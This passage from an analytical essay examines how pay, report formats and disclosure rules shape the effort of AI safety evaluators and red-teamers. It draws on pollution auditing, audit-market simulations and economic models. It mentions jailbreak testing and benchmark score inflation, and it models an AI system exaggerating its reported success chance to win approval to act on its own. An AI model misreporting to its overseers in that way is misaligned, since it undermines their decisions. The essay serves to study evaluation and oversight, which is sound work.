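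Some designs for testing safeguards build in this bias on purpose. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could argue that its safeguards keep the risk of misuse low. Red-teamers try to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how many they get over time. It uses the results to estimate how long a malicious novice would need, and whether that would put the novice off. If red-teamers work half as hard as real attackers, the safeguards will look about twice as strong, so the argument depends on red-teamers trying hard. Each red-teamer is therefore given the goal of adding as much as possible to the estimated risk, and the developer has to defend the claim that red-teamers have good incentives. The developer would also pay cash for jailbreaks that outsiders report, and buy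 jailbreaks on black markets when they cost less than a novice might spend.

Leicht worries that evaluators with a stake in AI seeming dangerous will be drawn to tests that could produce frightening results about what a model can do, because such results are popular with journalists, company founders and people on social media. A model that does something alarming in 1% of runs makes almost as good a headline as one that does it in half of them, so evaluators have little incentive to work out how often a model would misbehave in ordinary use, which may matter more. Developers can also benefit from these results, since a frightening capability is also impressive.

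The two-flaw version of the running example shows how this could distort a search. Suppose a dramatic flaw and a dull one each exist with probability 0.1, the evaluator searches for them separately with c = 0.1 for each, and a = 0. If publicity makes the dramatic flaw worth 0.5 and the dull one worth 0.2, the evaluator chooses e = 0.5 for the first and e = 0.2 for the second, even if the dull flaw would cause ten times as much harm. Verification doesn't correct this, because both findings would be genuine.

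Leicht would like evaluators to be for-profit firms that are less attached to a mission and work for government institutes and civil-society groups with no stake in the evaluation industry. The choice of client seems to matter more than the profit motive. A firm has a reason to find little if it relies on developers for repeat business, but depending on a regulator gives it a reason to find whatever the regulator cares about. If the regulator cares more about harm than headlines, the firm would be properly rewarded for finding harmful flaws that are too dull to attract attention.

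The argument for using evaluators who want to find danger looks sound for a narrow search, where someone else has decided what counts as a flaw. It's weaker when the evaluator also decides what to look for. Most AI evaluators have a good deal of influence over both what counts as a flaw and what to look for.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best field evidence on what happens when a principal changes auditors' incentives comes from Gujarat, India, where Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator. Since 1996, a court-ordered scheme had required factories with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a standard report to the factory and the regulator.

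The scheme already barred auditors from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row, and they could lose their licence for false reports. But the factory chose and paid the auditor. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (around $480) on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000, so some auditors must have been skipping measurements and making up the numbers.

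For the experiment, the researchers randomly picked 233 of 473 factories for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. They changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They measured the same pollutants in the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. These repeat visits are back-checks.
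- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also had the engineers back-check factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for particles in chimney gases, and that 73% were at between 75% and 100% of the limit. The engineers found that 59% of the factories exceeded the limit and only 19% were in that range. Across all the pollutants, the auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limits.

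Under the new system that figure fell to about 5%, a drop of around 80%. The improvement doesn't seem to come from better auditors joining the scheme, because audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more violations at the factories in the new one. Some false reporting continued, as auditors in the new system still put 39% of factories just under the particle limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

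About six months after the last audits, factories in the new system were also polluting less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The reduction was mostly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest factories, for which the regulator reserved its harshest penalties. The share of readings within the limits barely changed. A few very dirty factories under the old system account for part of the average effect, which shrinks to about 0.11 standard deviations if the top 1% of readings are capped, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were real. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and produced $7,300 in benefits.

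The experiment tested all of these changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues had too few factories to test them separately, and they doubt that some would work alone. Extra pay without back-checks, for instance, would let auditors pocket the money or pass it back to the factory. Back-checks without random assignment would leave auditors with a reason to be lenient, since factories would still choose whom to hire.

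There is some evidence about the individual parts of the new system, but none of it comes from random assignment. Reported pollution in the new system had been drifting down, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when accuracy pay began. This suggests that accuracy pay made auditors more truthful, although something else might have changed at the same time. Weaker evidence suggests that auditors also reported more accurately at factories in the old system after the engineers had recently back-checked one of their clients in that system.

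A calculation of the auditors' costs supports the same conclusion. For an auditor who had been inventing readings, doing the work properly cost about 26,000 rupees more per factory, while the new system paid only about 21,000 more than the old one. On average, the higher pay didn't make honest work more profitable than taking the fee and inventing the readings. The auditors probably also worried about what the back-checks would reveal and whether they would keep their place in the scheme.

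In the running example's terms, random assignment and central payment lowered a by removing the reward for pleasing the factory. Back-checks raised d, the chance that a false report comes to light, and accuracy pay raised L. The results fit the formula, but they mostly concern effort that is easy to specify. The auditors knew which pollutants to measure, where and how. An AI evaluator may have to invent an attack that nobody has tried, and a second evaluator's failure to find the same flaw is very weak evidence about the first evaluator's work.

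The starting point was also different. Gujarat's auditors competed on price to sell favourable reports, and there is no evidence that today's AI evaluators do anything like that. The experiment is more relevant to a future in which developers must be audited and can shop around among commercial firms. Reputation might not prevent the same problem in that market. Duflo and colleagues note some evidence that Gujarat auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge higher prices, but the market as a whole still produced very unreliable reports.

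### Simulated markets for AI audits

No one has run a comparable experiment on AI evaluators, so the evidence specific to AI comes from theoretical models. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) models how a government should reward auditors of AI companies when it can't tell good auditors from bad ones. The companies race to bring a new capability to market and can go faster by neglecting safety. Auditors choose to be high-quality or low-quality. Being high-quality costs 1 unit more and, in the main example, catches 60% of unsafe companies, while low-quality auditors catch none. The companies see this choice before deciding how safely to behave. Over time, auditors and companies copy whichever of their peers are doing best.

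One way to reward the auditors is to pay a bounty for each unsafe company they catch. The other, which Bova and co-authors call a vigilant incentive, pays every auditor up front and takes the money back if the auditor fails to catch an unsafe company. The table shows what an auditor earns under each scheme in their main example, where the payment is 1.2 units.

| How the companies behave | Bounty, high-quality auditor | Bounty, low-quality auditor | Vigilant, high-quality auditor | Vigilant, low-quality auditor |
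|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safely | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafely | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safely only if the auditor is high-quality | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

With the bounty, the low-quality auditor always does better. A bounty above about 1.67 units would make high-quality auditing profitable as long as companies kept behaving unsafely. But companies would soon learn to behave safely in front of a high-quality auditor, who would then have nobody to catch. Auditors would stop investing in quality, and companies would go back to behaving unsafely. Bova and co-authors find that spending more on bounties doesn't help.

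The vigilant incentive rewards high-quality auditing in the last row, where companies behave safely because the auditing is good. In the simulation, many, but not all, auditors then choose to be high-quality when the risk is serious. If companies behave safely whoever is watching, an auditor can save money by lowering its standards, and unsafe behaviour can then return.

The bounty in this model is a form of b. The running example suggests that raising b always increases effort, but it holds p fixed. In the model, companies lower p when they see a good auditor, and effort falls with it. How far this applies to AI depends on the flaw. A company knows whether it has skipped a safety test, so it can tailor that decision to the auditor, but it usually doesn't know about a jailbreak that nobody has found yet. Bounties therefore look more promising for finding technical flaws than for checking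 a company's practices.

The vigilant incentive also relies on the strong assumption that the government discovers every miss. If it discovered only a fraction d of them, a low-quality auditor would keep the money the rest of the time, and the payment would have to exceed 1/d units to make high quality worthwhile. If it discovered one miss in ten, for example, the payment would have to exceed 10 units instead of 1. Bova and co-authors acknowledge that their scheme needs a government that can monitor the AI market closely, but a government that could do this well would have less need of auditors.

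*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes a much more detailed simulation, with six AI companies, 51 groups of consumers, a regulator, several kinds of funder and an evaluator that publishes benchmark scores. The companies, regulator and funders are controlled by language models in some runs and by simple programmed rules in others. Most of the paper is about whether benchmarks should be public or private, but an appendix covers evaluator capture, the risk that an evaluator's dependence on the companies it tests will corrupt its results.

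In the capture runs, the evaluator charges companies for extra submissions and publishes only the best score. It also sells early information about how new benchmarks will weight different skills. The simulation draws on real events, such as Meta's private testing of 27 versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, before it released Llama 4. Picking the best of many tries inflates a score even if no version is better than the others. With ten tries and normally distributed noise, the best result is on average about 1.5 standard deviations too high.

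When the evaluator sold its services, market concentration rose in 30 runs with programmed rules, but the rise was small enough to be due to chance. Concentration fell in the runs with language models, but there were only two. In both, the gap between benchmark scores and what consumers actually got from the models widened slightly, by about 0.01 on average. Dave and colleagues call the difference in concentration between the two kinds of run suggestive and say that neither effect is established.

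Two runs can't support much more than that. The widening gap is the more believable result, but the simulation's rules make it likely, since companies can buy extra chances at a high score. The simulated evaluator also never decides how carefully to test, so more runs couldn't show whether taking developers' money makes an evaluator less diligent. To find that out, researchers would have to let the simulated evaluator choose its effort, or vary how real AI evaluators are paid and then check their work, as Duflo and colleagues did with environmental auditors in Gujarat.

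## How verdicts, grades and lists of findings change the search

The formula for effort compared two payoffs, one for a null report and one for a verified finding, because the evaluator could make only those two reports. Real formats vary in how many reports they allow. A coarse format allows few, such as pass and fail, while a fine one allows many, such as grades or an itemised list of flaws. If two discoveries lead to the same report, the evaluator usually gets the same fee, credit and chance of more work for either, so it gains nothing from a search that could tell them apart.

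Finer formats don't always produce more search, because they can include a report that the evaluator can safely write without having looked. The principal can sometimes get more work by refusing to accept that report.

### Taking away "inconclusive"

Suppose an evaluator is asked whether a system is safe, and the system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. The evaluator gets a payoff of 1 for a right verdict, 0 for a wrong one, and 0.7 for "inconclusive", because nobody can show that answer was wrong. A full search always reveals the truth but lowers the payoff by 0.35.

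An evaluator that searches gets 1 − 0.35 = 0.65, while one that writes "inconclusive" without searching gets 0.7, so the evaluator doesn't search. If the principal stops accepting "inconclusive", an evaluator that doesn't search has to guess, which is worth only 0.5 on average, so searching becomes the better choice.

In practice, searches sometimes fail. If one search in five reveals nothing, an evaluator that must give a verdict guesses in those cases and is right half the time. Searching is then worth 0.8 + 0.1 − 0.35 = 0.55, still more than the 0.5 from guessing without a search. The principal gets a real search, but 10% of the verdicts are wrong and look exactly like the correct ones.

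The principal can do better by making "inconclusive" less attractive without banning it. The table compares the three policies when one search in five fails.

| Policy on "inconclusive" | Best payoff without searching | Payoff from searching | What the principal gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted, worth 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.59 | No search, every report inconclusive |
| Refused | 0.50 | 0.55 | Search, 10% of verdicts wrong |
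| Accepted, worth 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.56 | Search, 20% of reports inconclusive, no wrong verdicts |

The last policy is clearly the best of the three, but it needs the payoff for "inconclusive" to be between 0.5 and about 0.56. Below that range, an evaluator whose search failed will guess rather than admit it. Above it, the evaluator won't search. (In general the upper limit is 1 − k/s, where k is the cost of a search and s is the chance that it succeeds.) The two limits meet when a search costs 0.4. Above that cost, neither a ban nor a lower payoff will get the evaluator to search, and a ban replaces harmless reports of "inconclusive" with random guesses. A principal that doesn't know the evaluator's costs could instead accept "inconclusive" only with a record of what the evaluator tried.

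Sometimes "inconclusive" is the most useful verdict an evaluator can give. Readers would have learned less if METR had been forced to pick one of its three very different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The example also assumes even odds. In the running example only one system in five has a serious flaw, so an evaluator that always writes "safe" is right 80% of the time. It earns an average of 0.8 without doing any work, compared with 0.65 for a perfect search, and banning "inconclusive" makes no difference. The principal would have to penalize a wrong "safe", not just pay nothing for it. A penalty of at least 0.75 would be enough here, because it would bring the idle evaluator's average down to 0.65 or less.

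A more serious problem for AI is that a wrong verdict counts against the evaluator only if someone discovers it. A developer will probably object to a wrong "unsafe", but a wrong "safe" may go unnoticed. If the odds are again even, search always works, and people discover only one wrong "safe" in ten, an evaluator that writes "safe" every time gets 0.95 on average without searching. Forcing it to choose a side would then lead it to pass systems it hadn't searched. Searching would be the better choice only if people discovered at least seven wrong passes in ten.

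### Szalay's model of clear advice

The idea of removing the middle options comes from Szalay (2005), *The Economics of Clear Advice and Extreme Options*. In his model, an agent gathers information and then picks an action, and the principal can limit which actions are available. The two agree on the best action once the facts are known. They disagree only about how much information to gather first, because the agent does all the work and the principal shares the benefit.

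In his opening example, the truth is at one end of a scale, in the middle or at the other end, with probabilities of 3/8, 1/4 and 3/8 respectively. The principal and the agent each lose 4 if the action is one step away from the truth and 16 if it is two steps away. An agent who doesn't know the truth does best by picking the middle action, which loses 3 on average. Knowing the truth would avoid that loss, so the agent will search only if the effort of searching is equivalent to a loss of less than 3.

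Now suppose the principal bans the middle action. An ignorant agent has to pick one of the ends and loses 7 on average. An informed agent loses 1 on average, because the truth is in the middle a quarter of the time, so being informed is now worth 6. The ban hurts both agents, but it hurts the ignorant one more, because an ignorant agent always wants the middle.

A ban that produces more search can still leave the two parties worse off overall. Without search they lose 6 between them, and with the ban they lose 2 plus the cost of the search, so the ban helps them jointly only if the search costs less than 4. If it costs between 4 and 6, the agent still searches, but the search costs more than it is worth to the pair. If it costs between 3 and 4, the pair gains, but the agent is worse off than before and the principal has to compensate it.

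Szalay thinks this explains some real institutions. A judge who finds the evidence insufficient still has to acquit or convict, and a competition authority sometimes has to say whether a merger would harm consumers. Because the authority can't answer "on the one hand, on the other hand", it thinks harder before it takes a position.

His result depends on several conditions, and AI evaluation meets some of them better than others:

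- The agent has to share the principal's aims once it knows the facts. A mission-driven nonprofit may come close. A firm that depends on developers for repeat business doesn't, and would respond to a ban by passing everything.
- The principal has to stick to the ban. When an honest evaluator has searched and truly can't tell, everyone would be better off if the principal accepted that answer, so a regulator would be under pressure to make exceptions. If evaluators expect exceptions, the ban loses its effect.
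- The agent has to be fairly well motivated already. One that hardly cares about the outcome will guess, and one that cares a great deal will search without a ban.
- The agent can't have strong career reasons to search, because these might make the ban unnecessary.

How much of the middle of the scale the principal should ban depends on where the truth tends to lie. In one of Szalay's calculations, the best ban covers only about 4.5% of the scale when the truth is equally likely to be anywhere on it. The best ban covers about 17% when nearly all cases lie at the two ends, and if the ends are likely enough, the principal should ban everything between them. A pass-or-fail format therefore looks better suited to a question with two real answers, such as whether a safeguard has a universal jailbreak, than to a matter of degree, such as how long a task a model can complete.

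If the agent responds to money and the principal can vary its pay with what it reports, the principal should no longer ban middle reports. It should let the agent admit that the search failed, act sensibly on that answer, and pay less for it, as in the last row of the table above. The agent also earns more the further its report is from what everyone expected. To stop the agent from exaggerating, the principal acts on each report more strongly than the evidence justifies, so an agent who cares about the outcome is worse off if it reports falsely. A regulator seems unlikely to overreact like this on purpose.

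### Stopping at the first flaw

A verdict can also cut a search short. Suppose a system has three areas to examine, such as biology, cyber security and the behaviour of agents, and each independently has a 0.3 chance of containing a serious flaw. Under a pass-or-fail format, the evaluator gets a credit of 1 for a justified "fail" and nothing for a "pass". Searching one area thoroughly takes effort equivalent to 0.2 of a credit.

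Searching the first area is worthwhile, because the expected credit of 0.3 exceeds the cost of 0.2. If the evaluator finds nothing, it searches the second area and then the third. It stops once it finds a flaw, because the system has already failed and another flaw would earn no more credit. It finds a flaw with probability 1 − 0.7³, so it reports an average of 0.66 flaws per system, while the average system has 0.9. If it instead gets a credit of 1 for each flaw, every area is worth searching, and it finds all the flaws, an average of 0.9 per system.

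Grades fall between verdicts and lists of findings. Suppose an evaluator can give three grades, for no flaws, one flaw, and two or more, and gains 1 for each step down. It then stops searching only after finding two flaws.

| Format | Areas searched on average | Flaws found on average | Flaws missed on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 2.19 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| Three grades | 2.91 | 0.87 | 0.03 |
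| List with credit for each flaw | 3 | 0.90 | 0 |

One extra grade recovers most of the loss in this example because there are few areas and the steps between grades are large enough. With ten areas, an evaluator using a pass-or-fail format would find 0.97 flaws on average, compared with 3 for an evaluator credited for each flaw. If the second flaw were worth only half as much as the first, the expected credit for continuing would be 0.15, below the 0.2 needed to justify searching another area, and the evaluator would stop after finding one.

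An evaluator that passes a system has searched all three areas under every format in the table, so early stopping doesn't weaken null reports. It does leave flaws in systems that fail. If the developer fixes the one reported flaw and the principal treats the matter as closed, about a third of the failed systems still have another serious flaw in an area that nobody searched. The developer could avoid this by abandoning the system, or the principal could by ordering a complete new evaluation after each fix. But developers usually patch and release, and evaluators often have only a few days with a model. Under a pass-or-fail format, the experts who found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours would have earned no further credit for finding other weaknesses in the safeguard.

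One objection to paying evaluators by the item is that they will look for whatever is easiest to find. Suppose a system also has many trivial flaws, such as refusing a harmless request because of an odd word. Searching for one takes 0.1 units of effort and succeeds nine times in ten. With 0.6 units available, an evaluator could search the three serious areas and expect to find 0.9 flaws, or run six trivial searches and expect to find 5.4. If every item earned equal credit, it would choose the trivial searches, and its report would make its work look much more productive.

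The usual response is to weight items by severity. If a trivial flaw earns 0.1 instead of 1, the expected credit from looking for one is 0.09, which is not worth the effort, so the evaluator goes back to the serious areas. At any weight below one sixth, the serious areas offer more credit per unit of effort, so an evaluator who can't search everything searches them first.

This reply seems right, but the parties will then argue over the weights. An evaluator with credit at stake will want to call its findings severe, and the developer will want to call them minor, so someone else should set the scale before the work begins. The weights also have to reflect harm rather than publicity, or dramatic flaws will draw effort away from duller, more harmful ones, as Leicht described. The principal also needs a rule for what counts as one finding, because a tester who has found one jailbreak can often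 produce twenty by rewording it. Counting causes instead of prompts removes most of the temptation to pad the list this way, though it isn't always clear whether two jailbreaks have the same cause.

### When pay follows the decision

An evaluator gets credit for a list only if somebody treats a long list differently from a short one. *Moral Hazard in Delegated Bayesian Persuasion* (Youmbi Fotso, Chen and Zhu, 2026) shows how much this matters. Bayesian persuasion is the branch of economics that studies how someone can influence a decision by choosing what information to produce. In the paper's version, a principal hires an investigator, who decides in private how to investigate, and a third party acts on the result. AI auditors who certify a system's safety are one example the paper has in view.

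In this model, the reader learns from the investigator's report exactly how likely each possibility is, and the investigator can't alter or hide anything. But the principal can base pay only on what the reader does. If the reader can either release a system or delay it, the principal can set only two levels of pay, however detailed the report is.

Youmbi Fotso and colleagues show that a principal may then be unable to get some investigations done, however much it pays. For example, it might want to know which of the releasable systems are almost certainly safe and which are only probably safe. The principal releases both kinds, so the investigator gets the same pay for both. If more precise information always costs more to produce, the investigator won't do the work of separating them. A third possible decision, such as release to a limited group, would let the principal reward that work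 with a third level of pay. A principal that asks for grades therefore gets more information from them if it also takes a different action for each grade.

If an investigation can be obtained at all, the lowest average payment that will obtain it equals what the investigator could earn elsewhere, plus the cost of the investigation, minus whatever value the investigator places on the result for its own reasons. An evaluator with a mission therefore costs less to hire.

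This price assumes that the principal can set payments as high or as low as it likes, including fines. In the running example, a search with e = 5/9 costs the evaluator about $15,400. If the evaluator has no better use for its time, then under the cheapest contract it pays the principal $15,400 for each approval and receives about $262,000 for each verified flaw, which on average exactly covers the cost of the search. No small nonprofit would sign such a contract. If the principal can't impose fines, the evaluator receives nothing for an approval and about $278,000 for a verified flaw, and the average payment doubles to about $30,900.

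A flat fee works only if the evaluator cares about the outcome exactly as much as the principal does. An evaluator that puts half as much weight on the outcome searches as if its costs were twice as high. A nonprofit that sincerely shares the principal's mission can therefore still search too little on a flat fee.

### When pay follows the truth

*Buying Opinions* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2023) studies an agent who investigates in private and then reports a conclusion that nobody can check at the time. It shows that the principal can still get essentially any investigation it wants, honestly reported, if both sides later observe the truth and the contract can refer to it. The contract pays more when the report points towards what turns out to be true and less when it doesn't, and the gap between the two payments determines how much the agent learns. If the agent is indifferent to risk and the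 principal can impose fines, the investigation costs the principal no more than if it could watch the agent work.

The result weakens when those conditions fail. Without fines, the principal may have to overpay, especially for a demanding search by an agent with poor alternatives, though it may still avoid overpaying for a modest or inexpensive search. The principal also has to compensate a risk-averse agent for accepting pay that depends on the outcome. This would matter for an evaluator with a small budget and only a few contracts a year.

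Whitmeyer and Zhang also give an example in which the option to leave undermines a contract. An agent starts out 60% sure that the answer is yes. The contract pays about 1 for a right report and almost nothing for a wrong one, which would lead the agent to keep learning until it was 75% or 25% sure. But if the agent can walk away after investigating and collect 0.65 elsewhere, it does better by learning less. It reports "yes" if it becomes 77% sure and leaves if its confidence drops to 52%. Leaving has the same effect as "inconclusive" in the earlier example, since it's a safe option for an agent that hasn't learned much. A principal that bans "inconclusive" from its report form should also ask what happens when an evaluator drops out.

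The largest obstacle for AI is that nothing that happens after release can prove a system had no flaw, though a flaw may come to light. Whitmeyer and Zhang call the situation "hopeless" if the principal's only source of information is the agent, but they point out that principals often have another. A baseball team invites a scout's recommended player to its own training facility before signing him, and the scout gets a bonus if the player makes the team. Such a bonus again ties pay to the principal's decision, with the limits already described, and it may also distort that decision. A regulator that owed a large bonus whenever it blocked a system, for example, would have a reason to block fewer.

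The principal could later compare some of an AI evaluator's results with more accurate ones. *Incentivizing Information Acquisition*, by Wu (2026), considers an agent that estimates a number, such as next week's demand for electricity. The principal has a fixed budget, can't impose fines and wants the most precise estimate possible. Wu shows that for most common patterns of error, the best scheme pays the agent the whole budget if its estimate is close enough to the truth and nothing otherwise.

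This is because, if errors follow a normal curve, harder work makes errors within one standard deviation of the truth more likely. The prize should therefore cover at least that range, and a careful agent then wins it at least 68% of the time. The agent can report any number, but the reward has only two levels, so a principal could ask evaluators for detailed estimates without a complicated scale of payments. Wu finds that the scheme still works in some standard cases where the principal sees only a noisy signal of the truth, which might describe a second, more expensive measurement of the same model.

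### The case for a sharp threshold

Many safety frameworks contain a threshold, such as OpenAI's "Critical" level, and a lot depends on which side of it a model falls. This gives an evaluator that wants a particular answer a reason to slant its report. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, argue that a gradual rule, in which a slightly better report brings slightly more freedom, can be worse than a threshold.

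In the model, an agent knows the chance that something will go well and reports a figure to a principal, who decides whether to allow it. The agent might be an AI system asking to act on its own, or a company reporting its own risk assessment. It incurs a loss for inaccuracy once the outcome is known, and gains if the principal approves. In the main example, the principal should approve whenever the true chance is above 0.4. The agent's loss from exaggerating is the square of the difference between its report and its belief, and its gain from approval is 0.09.

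If the principal naively approves every report of 0.4 or more, an agent that believes the chance is only 0.11 will claim 0.4, because it loses 0.29², or about 0.084, by lying and gains 0.09 from approval. But the principal can predict this and set the bar at 0.7. An agent with a true chance of exactly 0.4 would then lose 0.3² = 0.09 by claiming 0.7, which equals the gain from approval. Claiming 0.7 is therefore worthwhile for agents above 0.4 but not for those below, so the principal approves exactly the right cases even though many reports are false.

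A proportional rule does much worse. If the principal approves each report with a probability equal to the reported chance, every agent exaggerates by 0.045. The principal then approves an agent with a true chance of 0.3 about 35% of the time, although it should always refuse.

Lovén and Tarkoma show that the rule doesn't need a sudden jump, as long as approval rises steeply enough. In the example, the principal could refuse every report below 0.55, then raise the chance of approval in a straight line to certainty at 0.7. Slightly less steep rules lose very little, because the loss grows with the cube of the shortfall. The agent also can't care too much about approval. If approval were worth more than 0.36 in this example, even the penalty for claiming complete certainty would be too small to deter an agent below 0.4, and no bar would separate good cases from bad ones.

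This argument for sharp thresholds is good when the evaluator already knows the answer, but weaker when the evaluator has to search for it, which Lovén and Tarkoma don't model. Every agent with a true chance between 0.4 and 0.7 reports exactly 0.7, so an agent that already knows it is in that range gains nothing by finding out where. With a quadratic score, its expected reward for reporting 0.7 rises linearly with the true chance, so learning whether the chance is 0.45 or 0.65, when both are equally likely, is worth no more than knowing the average of 0.55. Without the threshold, the agent would report what it learned and score slightly better for it. The threshold therefore removes the reward for careful work on cases that aren't close to the break-even point, much as a pass-or-fail verdict removes the reward for finding a second flaw.

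The false reports also matter to anyone who uses them for another purpose, such as an insurer setting a premium. The insurer would want to know whether the chance was 0.45 or 0.65, and couldn't tell from a report of 0.7. Detecting the exaggeration from outcomes is slow because the number of cases needed rises with the inverse square of its size, so an exaggeration of 5 percentage points takes about 36 times as many cases to detect as one of 30. AI evaluators publish a handful of reports a year, and the principal may never observe some of the outcomes.

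### Key audit matters in company accounts

Financial auditing offers a test of what happens when a coarse report becomes more detailed. For a long time an auditor's report on a company's accounts was close to a single verdict, and for a large listed company the verdict was nearly always favourable. In 2013 the UK's audit regulator began requiring auditors of companies with a premium stock-market listing to describe the risks of serious misstatement that had most affected the audit, and how they had responded to them. International standards later introduced a similar requirement, called "key audit matters".

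The theory doesn't predict a large effect from this change. The auditor's fee didn't depend on how many matters it described, and a company with a long list could still get a favourable verdict. Extra detail would make auditors work harder only if someone acted on it, for instance if a company's audit committee asked tougher questions about a named risk or investors sued an auditor that had named a risk and then missed the problem.

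Studies of the UK reform reached different conclusions. *Impact of Auditor Report Changes on Financial Reporting Quality and Audit Costs* (Reid, Carcello, Li and colleagues, 2019) found that the quality of companies' accounts improved after the change, with no significant rise in audit fees or delays. *Consequences of Adopting an Expanded Auditor's Report in the United Kingdom* (Gutierrez, Minutti-Meza and colleagues, 2018) found no clear change in audit quality, audit fees or investors' reactions to the reports.

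Neither group could watch the auditors work, so both had to infer quality from published figures. Those figures could improve because auditors were more careful, or because managers took more care over an item they knew the auditor would describe in public. If fees did stay the same, the second explanation is at least as plausible as the first, since a much longer search would normally cost more.

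The mixed results are roughly consistent with the idea that a more detailed report has little effect until somebody attaches consequences to the details. They can't confirm it, because weak measures of quality would also produce mixed results. Key audit matters also differ from a list of flaws in an AI system. They describe where the auditor thought the risks were and what it did about them, and an auditor can describe a risk fully and accurately without having found anything wrong.

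## Whether evaluators should have to disclose everything they find

An evaluator can leave things off even the most detailed list of findings. Under voluntary disclosure, someone who holds checkable evidence may show it or withhold it, but can't fake it. Under mandatory disclosure, they have to show whatever they have, so the principal would see every flaw the evaluator found. But people decide how hard to search with the rule in mind, and several economists have argued that a duty to disclose can lead them to find less.

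### Why silence can give bad news away

Suppose five developers have systems worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to buyers. Each developer knows its own number and can prove it, but buyers know only the range. If all five stayed silent, buyers would value every system at the average of 3, so the developers with a 4 and a 5 would gain by showing their evidence. Buyers would then value the remaining three systems at their average of 2, so the developer with a 3 would disclose as well, followed by the one with a 2. That leaves only the developer with a 1, and buyers can infer its system's value even if it stays silent.

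Economists call this unravelling. *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2023) traces the argument to 1980 and 1981 papers by Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and Paul Milgrom. If the argument always held, a duty to disclose would be unnecessary.

It fails when buyers can't be sure that a silent developer has evidence, a case that Ronald Dye analysed in 1985. Suppose a system is equally likely to be worth 1 or 0, and only half of developers have evidence about theirs. Out of 100 developers, 25 can prove that their system is good, and they do. The other 75 stay silent, 50 because they have no evidence and 25 because they are hiding bad news. Half of the 50 have good systems, so buyers value a silent developer's system at 25/75, or one third. Developers with bad news therefore do better by staying silent than by admitting that their system is worth nothing.

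Readers of AI evaluations are in the same position, because an evaluator that reports no flaws may have found none. In the running example, an evaluator with e = 0.8 finds 160 flaws among 1,000 systems. If it hides half of them, it writes 920 null reports, and 120 of those (13%) concern flawed systems. An evaluator with e = 0.4 that disclosed everything would produce the same numbers. How much the reader learns depends on effort multiplied by the share of findings disclosed, so requiring the first evaluator to disclose everything would leave the reader worse off if the requirement cut its effort by more than half.

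### How a duty to disclose can reduce search

Suppose a system is equally likely to be worth 1 or 0, and its developer doesn't know which. A test costs 0.1 and reveals the answer. The developer earns whatever buyers think the system is worth.

If the developer has to disclose every result, and buyers believe it when it says it hasn't tested, they value an untested system at 0.5. Testing costs 0.1 and leads buyers to value the system at 1 or 0 with even odds, so the developer gets 0.4 on average and is better off not testing.

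Now suppose disclosure is voluntary. If buyers valued silence at 0.5, a developer that tested, showed a good result and hid a bad one would expect 0.75 − 0.1 = 0.65. This is more than the 0.5 it would get without testing, so developers would start testing. Buyers would realise that silence usually hides a failed test and would value it less. In the end, buyers value silence at 0 and every developer tests, because testing still yields 0.4 and not testing yields 0.

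The freedom to hide bad results therefore leads to more testing, and in this example buyers still learn every result. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, call it paradoxical that a seller will fail to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory.

A duty to disclose can deter a developer from testing even when the test is free. In the running example, a principal with a prior of 5% approves a system without reading any report. A developer facing that principal could only lose by testing, because only a bad result would change the decision. With a prior of 20%, the principal rejects untested systems, so the developer has a reason to commission a search even if it must publish the result. The argument against a duty to disclose is therefore most worrying when principals start out optimistic.

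More testing isn't always better, though. In the worked example, buyers learned which systems were worthless from tests that cost 0.1 each, but the tests didn't make any system more valuable or prevent any harm. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, distinguishes information that only provides foreknowledge from information that can raise value. He concludes that people have too much incentive to acquire information when disclosure is voluntary, and that mandatory disclosure is desirable for sellers.

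Suppose we change the example so that a bad system does 0.4 of damage to its buyer, and a test lets the buyer avoid this. Buyers now value an untested system at 0.3, and testing still yields 0.4, so the developer tests even under a duty to disclose. The duty deters developers only from tests that cost more than they are worth.

But if the damage falls on outsiders instead, buyers go back to paying 0.5 for an untested system, and the developer doesn't test, even though a test costing 0.1 would prevent 0.2 of damage on average. Frontier AI looks more like this second case, since much of the feared harm would fall on people who bought nothing from the developer.

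Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, find that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better overall for ordinary products. In their model, more firms investigate the risks of their products when they may keep quiet about bad results. Consumers therefore hear more good news, but they also buy some products that the makers know are dangerous. The choice of rule doesn't matter under strict liability, where a firm pays for all the harm its product causes however careful it was, because consumers who expect full compensation don't care about the risk. That result is little help with a catastrophe whose damages no AI developer could afford to pay.

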